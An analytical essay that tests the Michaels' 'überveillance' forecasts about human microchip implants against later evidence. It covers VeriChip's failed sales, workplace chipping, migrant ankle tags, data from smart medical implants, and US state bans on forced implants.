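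Clarke thought that nobody could make judgements about distant human futures, but that people could readily extrapolate some technologies from the present. By that standard, the Michaels were entitled to ask in 2010 what would happen if someone paired an implant with a phone. "Almost certainly" and "point of no return" go further than extrapolation allows. The charge of alarmism is fair against those phrases and the mistake about the British girl, but not against the questions about consent and removal, which arise as soon as one person gets a chip.

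### The mark of the beast

Revelation 13:16–18 describes a beast that forces everyone, rich and poor, free and slave, to receive a mark on the right hand or the forehead. Nobody can buy or sell without it, and the number of the beast is 666. In their 2010 article, the Michaels quote the passage and call the implanted chip a *charagma*, the Greek word for that mark. M.G. Michael also had this chapter in mind when he coined "überveillance". The religious framing that critics point to therefore comes from the Michaels themselves.

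It is less clear how much M.G. Michael wanted readers to believe. In 2010 he approached 666 as a biblical scholar, comparing solutions based on arithmetic, symbolism, riddles and gematria, the practice of giving letters numerical values. He noted the sensationalist books that had appeared around the year 2000, then asked whether the number was "in any way related" to technologies such as microchip implants. By raising the question at a technology conference, he treated the connection as worth discussing, but he may have been studying why people make it rather than making it himself. In the 2016 report, he did not quote Revelation, but he made a theologian's argument for privacy, defending a right "to sin" and to be redeemed away from anyone's gaze.

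Katina Michael seems to argue in secular terms when she writes alone. *Implantable Medical Device Tells All* (Michael, 2017) begins with her evidence to an Australian parliamentary inquiry, where she had said that metadata retention laws amounted to blanket surveillance. Her interview with Coda Story was about control, care and convenience. In the Sjöström interview, he brought up the Book of Revelation, and her comments afterwards dealt with cloning and removal. These examples show that she can make her case without the biblical framing, but they do not prove that she never uses it alone, and she co-wrote the joint article that does use it.

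The clearest objection to the biblical material came from Clarke, a friend, in the couple's own 2014 book. Clarke, who calls himself "positively agnostic", told M.G. Michael that he was uncomfortable when people used "666" symbolism. He preferred evidence from experience of the physical world to "ascientific assertions", and he doubted that such arguments won over many of the uncommitted, but he said he could not deny the legitimacy of other approaches. His point about evidence is hard to answer, since an engineer cannot learn from a prophecy whether a chip transmits, nor a legislator whether a patient consented. His point about persuasion is a guess, for which he offered no data.

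Clarke also suggested a secular reading of the passage, in which the intensity of its language, and of many Christians' response to it, reflects the revulsion people feel at physical intrusion into themselves and at a malevolent force controlling what they do. *The Fear Factor* (2006), a column in the trade publication RFID Journal, fits this reading. The columnist did not believe that RFID was the mark of the beast, but had met more than a few people who did, and was in "passionate agreement" with them on one subject, that nobody should implant RFID tags in people. Because the columnist reached that view without accepting the prophecy, the shared revulsion may explain the opposition to implants better than the biblical text does.

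People with implants faced the comparison to the mark of the beast directly. Ginsberg (2008), in *The Present Tense*, introduced an interview with Graafstra by calling the fear of human tagging "not an entirely unfounded fear", beside a caption about whether scripture warned of his coming. In an FAQ quoted in the Slashdot discussion, an implant user, apparently Graafstra, answered a question about the mark of the beast by saying that the chip wasn't required and that nobody would kill him for not having one. Sjöström told Michael that between 10 and 15 per cent of the reactions to his boarding pass were religious, that people cast him as a spokesman for Satan and that some sent death threats.

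A payment chip in the right hand resembles the mark in position and purpose, but the joke in the Slashdot answer identifies the flaw in the comparison. In Revelation, the beast forces everyone to take the mark, while Graafstra and Sjöström chose their chips and Gasson assumed that no one would ever have to have one. Compulsion is also the part of the Michaels' forecast with the least evidence behind it. Calling the chip a *charagma* suggests compulsion before anyone has shown that it is likely, and a reader who knows the passage may accept the suggestion without noticing.

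The case for regulating implants does not need the comparison with Revelation. An attacker can clone a VeriChip, a carrier cannot easily replace a compromised one, removal may require a surgeon, and a patient might receive a tagged artificial hip without being told. These are all reasons for rules on consent, disclosure and removal. The European ethics group reached its strict limits by arguing from human dignity. Without the biblical material, the Michaels would lose some urgency and the suggestion that implants will one day be universal, but they would keep all their grounds for a law against implanting people without consent.

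Religious belief would still matter to policy if a scheme such as national healthcare came to depend on implants. Michael asked what would then happen to citizens whose faith forbids them to accept one. Sjöström's correspondents show that such people exist, though not how many there are. A health service that required chips would have to decide whether to treat them without one, even if their reading of Revelation is wrong.

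## What later deployments show about the predictions

No country has made its health service, or any other public service, depend on an implanted chip. That does not refute most of the Michaels' forecasts, because few of them have a date. Katina Michael gave no year when she said in 2013 that chips would "inevitably perhaps" be injected. There was also no year in the headline of Asher and colleagues' 2009 report, which said that humans "will be implanted with microchips". A Wollongong newspaper published an estimate in 2009 that implants would take at least fifty years to become commonplace. They have not become commonplace so far, and the estimate would be wrong only if they did so before 2059. M.G. Michael's "We are here, now" is easier to check. He wrote it in 2016 about implants for constant tracking, when nearly all the non-medical chips in use were passive and could not report where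 anyone was.

### A million VeriChips by 2020

The most precise forecast the Michaels used came from others. Their 2010 article *Toward a State of Überveillance* cited forecasts that VeriChip would sell between 1 million and 1.4 million implants by 2020, and put the number of people who already had one at about 2,000. At one chip per person, the forecasts implied 500 to 700 times as many carriers. The number would have had to nearly double every year for ten years, growing by 86 to 93 per cent annually.

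VeriChip's accounts gave reason to doubt the predictions. According to RFID Journal's *Implantable RFID Business 'Not Self-Sustainable'* (2008), the implant unit had revenue of $3,000 in the first quarter of 2008 and lost $1.5 million. Its revenue for all of 2007 was less than $100,000. Florida Trend put that year's sales at $76,000 and reported a later fall to $43,000, despite an aggressive marketing campaign. The company had hoped that Medicare and Medicaid, the American public insurers, would pay for the chips, but they did not.

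Accounts differ on when VeriChip's maker, later called PositiveID, stopped marketing the implant. The company told investors in a 2012 prospectus that it had stopped actively marketing it in January 2008, which is hard to reconcile with RFID Journal's report of a new consumer campaign that April. *VeriMed's Human Implantable VeriChip Patient RFID* (2011) gives July 2010 as the date of the announcement that marketing had ended. Whichever date is right, the Michaels were citing forecasts of a million sales at about the time the maker abandoned the product, or well after it.

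In January 2012 a company owned by Scott Silverman, VeriChip's former chief executive, bought the implant business and an online health-record service for a $200,000 promissory note and a tenth of its own shares. It too later stopped marketing the chip for people. PositiveID also had a 2009 agreement with the manufacturer Medical Components for a medical product containing the chip, and the firm that acquired the chip assets in 2016 planned to use them to identify implanted medical devices.

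The best later count of people with chips comes from *The Use of Chip Implants for Workers* (Graveling, Winski and Dixon, 2018), a study for the European Parliament. It found estimates of between 2,000 and 10,000 worldwide, for all makes of chip and all uses. None came from an accredited source, and Graveling, Winski and Dixon suspected that the people supplying the numbers had an interest in inflating them. The estimates may also be too low, because some carriers may not want to be counted. According to IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, a forum for hobbyists with implants went underground after strangers filled it with posts about the mark of the beast.

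Even the highest estimate is one per cent of the lower sales forecast. The study appeared two years before the 2020 deadline, but even a tenfold increase by then would have brought the total to only 100,000. The forecasts were wrong, and better counting is unlikely to close the gap. The Michaels chose to cite these forecasts, which others had produced.

### Nightclubs, offices and a Swedish railway

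People who got chips mostly used them to open doors or pay for things. The Baja Beach Club in Barcelona began offering VeriChips in March 2004 so that favoured customers could use them to enter its VIP lounge and pay for drinks. *For VIPs, this implant is a must* (Parloff, 2004) reported that six people had accepted by May. The owner explained that customers were keenest at about two in the morning, after a night of drinking, which was "not the right atmosphere" for the procedure. Katina Michael visited in 2009 and told Coda Story that the club had by then chipped more than a hundred patrons.

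Michael and Michael studied the club themselves in *The diffusion of RFID implants for access control and epayments* (2010), analysing an interview with the IT manager who had built the system and what they could find about the club online. They concluded that the application worked but that its complexity had slowed its spread when people were trying it out. They called uptake for access control poor worldwide and suggested that this might be only a short-term trend, but sixteen years later it no longer looks short-term. The paper is franker about weak demand than their other 2010 article.

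Workplace schemes were small as well. Graveling and colleagues found two chipped workers at CityWatcher, an American security company, and about 150 at Epicenter, a business centre in Stockholm, where the main benefit was convenience. The president of Three Square Market, a Wisconsin technology firm, estimated that the company had implanted around 1,000 people, all volunteers. The company also offered the chip in a wristband, which has the same function, needs no injection and can be taken off, so customers have little reason to choose the implant.

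Sweden probably had the most chip implant users for its size, with estimates of 2,000 to 3,000 people in 2017. Michael told Coda Story that SJ, the national rail company, had "created implantables for VIP customers". According to Graveling and colleagues, however, SJ implanted nobody and was testing a system that let passengers who already had a chip link it to their ticket. The difference matters for a forecast about institutions pushing chips on people, because SJ was adapting to chips that passengers already had.

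Two schemes came closer to the Michaels' fears. Early press reports said that 160 staff of Mexico's attorney general had received chips, but the figure later fell to the attorney general and 18 others. Nobody has established whether they volunteered, but the chips were apparently required for entry to a new anti-crime information centre, which suggests some compulsion. In Florida, VeriChip launched a voluntary two-year trial for 200 people with Alzheimer's disease. SecureIDNews' *90+ Alzheimers Patients Get Chipped* reported that more than 90 patients and caregivers had received implants by the end of the launch, and quoted Silverman's claim of "virtually 100 percent enrollment". Katina Michael had named dementia as one condition where care would be used to argue for control. The trial shows that a company approached such patients, but not that anyone used the chips to control them.

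Voluntary chips can still produce surveillance, because an employer that stores the readings from its doors has a record of when each carrier was in the building. For this reason, Graveling and colleagues considered European data protection law relevant even to volunteers, and they wanted employers to ensure that people who refused a chip were not disadvantaged. However, a key card produces the same record, so the surveillance comes from the door system rather than the implant.

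In her last editorial, in December 2017, Michael expected the fashion for journalists getting chipped on camera to give way to a "potential flood" of active non-medical uses, but this has not happened. She also quoted, with some suspicion, a forecast she attributed to the medical device manufacturer Medtronic that everyone would have an implanted sensor. In the later Coda Story interview, she described implants as something that "comes and goes as a fad", but still asked when the market would be ready for the next step.

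### COVID-19 and the ankle tag

The Michaels also suggested that a pandemic might require implants. VeriChip's maker, PositiveID, was also working on infectious disease at the time. PositiveID (2010) reported that it had agreed in April to pay a partner $160,000 for the second phase of a rapid flu detection system.

When COVID-19 arrived, governments mostly used phones. Contact-tracing apps recorded other phones nearby over Bluetooth, people scanned QR codes at restaurant doors, and many countries issued vaccination certificates on a screen or on paper. A passive implanted chip could not have replaced the tracing apps, because it cannot detect another chip, but it could have held a certificate. In 2021 the head of DSruptive Subdermals, an implant company, demonstrated a chip holding a certificate in his own arm, though the company did not offer it for sale.

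Katina Michael told Coda Story that police in Western Australia had bought $3 million worth of tracking anklets for people who broke quarantine during the pandemic. The purchase supports her view that authorities will use health as a reason for control. It also shows that authorities could track people continuously without an implant.

Offender tracking followed a similar course. Clarke had expected the move from ankle bracelet to implant to be straightforward, but courts still put GPS tags on offenders' ankles. When the North Dakota Senate Judiciary Committee considered a ban on forced implants in 2007, one senator asked how it would affect the electronic monitoring of sex offenders, and the committee compared bracelets with implanted devices.

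An ankle tag is more practical than an implant for GPS tracking. Receiving satellite signals and transmitting a position drains a battery quickly, so the wearer must keep recharging the tag. An implant with the same function would need either a battery too large to fit comfortably under the skin or surgery whenever the power ran out. A tag can also detect when someone cuts the strap, and an officer can remove it when the court order ends.

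In May 2006, Silverman proposed chipping immigrants and guest workers, so the later tracking of migrants is an especially close test of the predictions. Immigration and Customs Enforcement in the United States tracks migrants with ankle monitors, wrist-worn devices and a phone app that checks the user's face. In 2025 it moved to put ankle monitors on many more of the roughly 180,000 people in its monitoring programme. In Britain, the Home Office ran a pilot that put GPS tags on up to 600 migrants. The data protection regulator found in 2024 that the Home Office had not properly assessed how far this intruded on their privacy. Silverman and his critics were right that governments would want to identify and follow migrants, but he was wrong about the device, which is worn or carried rather than implanted.

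### Implants that doctors fit

The best evidence for the Michaels' predictions comes from medical implants. In 2016 Ross Compton's house in Middletown, Ohio, burned down. He told police that he had packed some belongings, broken a window with his cane and thrown the bags out before escaping. Police got a warrant for the data in his pacemaker, and a cardiologist who reviewed his heart rate and rhythm thought it highly improbable that a man in his condition had done all this so quickly. Prosecutors charged Compton with arson and insurance fraud, and in 2017 a judge allowed them to use the data. He died in 2020, before his trial.

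Compton had accepted the pacemaker to treat his heart, and the state used its data as evidence against him. The case also fits the Michaels' warning that surveillance can be omnipresent without being omniscient, since heart rate data does not show what a person was carrying and the cardiologist had to infer it. The inference may have been right, but the case never went to trial, so no jury weighed it.

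A lawsuit over an artificial knee raises the problem of consent more directly. Tahir and Norman reported in November, in *'Smart' Implants Are Driving Up Health Costs* (2026), that Steve Russak, a 70-year-old Californian, woke from surgery to a text message from Zimmer Biomet, which made his new knee. The company sent four more over the next few days, asking him to use an app he knew nothing about. The knee, a Persona IQ, contains a lithium-ion battery, sensors and a transmitter. According to International Business Times UK's *Man Says Doctor Implanted Data-Collecting Smart Knee Without His Consent* (2026), it records step count, walking speed, stride length and distance, among other measurements.

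Russak is suing his doctor, Zimmer Biomet and Canary Medical, which helped develop the device, over what he calls an "unauthorized implantation". He says he should have had the chance to refuse the data collection or the knee itself. MATR's *He got a 'smart knee' replacement* (2026) reports that his complaint alleges the doctor admitted not telling earlier patients about the electronics either. A second patient is also suing. No court has yet ruled on the allegations, and the doctor did not respond to the reporters.

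Russak's artificial knee would send his data to his clinicians and Zimmer only if he authorised it, and he has chosen not to set up the data service, so he is not under continuous surveillance. But the implant still restricts him, as he says he recently could not have an MRI scan because of it. The Michaels had raised a similar problem when they asked what a VeriChip subscriber should do if they wanted to cancel after a year, though removing a chip from an arm is a minor operation compared with replacing an artificial knee.

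The case supports the Michaels' argument that consent matters, but it is awkward for their distinction between medical and non-medical devices, because the medical implants that Michael and Michael had accepted in 2013 included pacemakers and chips in artificial knees. The distinction therefore does not help predict where problems will arise. Gasson's warning about hip replacements tagged without the patient's knowledge was closer to Russak's complaint.

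Money may partly explain why the smart knee implant fared differently from the VeriChip. VeriChip failed to persuade public insurers to pay for its product. Tahir and Norman report that Medicare and private insurers now pay doctors to monitor smart implants, though researchers say the implants' usefulness is unproven. Patients need the new joint anyway and the sensors come with it, so the knee doesn't depend on public demand for a chip, which VeriChip never managed to create.

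Brain implants could produce more sensitive data, but few people have the newest kind. Neuralink, Elon Musk's company, first implanted its device in a person in January 2024 and reported twelve recipients by September 2025. Its recipients are volunteers in medical trials. The device is an active implant that reads brain signals and sends them wirelessly to a computer, which people with paralysis can then control by thinking about movement. It transmits data that no phone could collect. Many more people have deep brain stimulators for conditions such as Parkinson's disease, and some of these devices also record brain activity.

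Legal protection for such data is recent and uneven. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information it yields, and Colorado and California added neural data to their consumer privacy laws in 2024. The two state laws mainly govern what companies do with the data. They would not by themselves stop police from obtaining it with a warrant, as investigators did with Compton's heart record.

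### How the verdict changes with the meaning of the word

The Michaels' predictions about überveillance in the broad sense held up much better. A phone supplies a person's identity and location, and a smartwatch can add their pulse, the three kinds of data the couple expected someone to combine. The migrant-monitoring app and the COVID-19 tools used devices many people already carried. In the same 2017 editorial, Michael predicted payment systems that would use both "invasive" tokens and methods with no token, such as the facial recognition Alibaba was already using in Chinese branches of KFC. Paying by face later spread in China, while payment implants remain rare.

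The broad forecast deserves somewhat less credit because it extended a visible trend. Mobile networks could already locate phones when M.G. Michael coined "überveillance", and companies were already linking databases. The forecast has also only partly come true, since in most places the phone company, the police and the maker of the watch still hold separate records. Michael reported that her biohacker friends kept telling her that mass data collection was a bigger issue than forced implants. Judging by the evidence since then, they better anticipated where the surveillance would come from.

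In the narrow sense, the forecast has mostly failed so far. Compulsory identity chips have not appeared, apart from the doubtful case in Mexico, and voluntary ones remain rare. Medical implants that record and transmit data exist, but they monitor the heart or a joint, and doctors fit them to treat patients.

### Whether the warnings prevented the harm

The Michaels had denied that compulsory chipping was inevitable, so its absence is consistent with what they wrote. A defender could argue that warnings prevented it, but would need evidence that someone planned to impose implants and that the warnings changed their mind. Without that evidence, the argument would count either outcome in the Michaels' favor, because the spread of chips would be taken as proof that the warning was right and their absence as proof that it worked.

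Wisconsin's legislature passed the first American ban on forced implants before M.G. Michael coined "überveillance" in a lecture in Australia in May 2006, so the term could not have influenced the bill. The governor signed it that same month. The Michaels had published an article on microchipping people in 2005, but nothing connects it to the Wisconsin law. M.G. Michael presented a paper on the American anti-chipping laws in 2009, when several were already in force.

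North Dakota and California followed Wisconsin in 2007, Missouri and Oklahoma in 2008, Arkansas and Nevada in 2019, and Indiana in 2020. This list is incomplete. Security Boulevard's *Will 2026 See a ChatGPT Moment for Microchip Implants* (2026) refers to efforts by at least 13 states besides the one where legislators had just proposed a new bill. That bill would forbid employers from even asking workers to get an implant, or from using implanted tracking or identification technology to manage them. It therefore goes further than requiring consent, as the Michaels thought the law should.

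Graveling and colleagues reported that Three Square Market's president believed forced implants were illegal throughout the United States, but the protection comes from a patchwork of state laws. The European Union had no specific law on employers' use of implants in 2018 and relied on general rules about privacy, human rights and employment. Compulsory chips did not spread there either, so factors other than a specific ban can keep employers from imposing them. One may be that employers had little use for the chips.

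Bans on compulsion also cannot explain why so few people bought chips voluntarily. Public hostility may have contributed. VeriChip listed privacy concerns and bad publicity as business risks, and Florida Trend linked the company's decline to the state laws and to studies from late 2007 that suggested a connection between implanted transponders and cancer in laboratory animals. But most of 2007 had passed before those studies became news, and the company sold only $76,000 worth of chips that year. Insurers also did not reimburse the cost of the implant, and the company acknowledged in a filing that doctors might be reluctant to recommend it.

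The closest example of a compulsory scheme that legislators considered and dropped is from Papua, Indonesia, where the provincial legislature discussed implanting chips in some people with HIV in 2008 to monitor them. It left the proposal out of the bylaw it passed that December. The case shows that the Michaels' fear of forced implants had some basis. It is not evidence that their work prevented such implants, because nothing links the legislators' decision to that work, and no implant on the market could have tracked those patients anyway.
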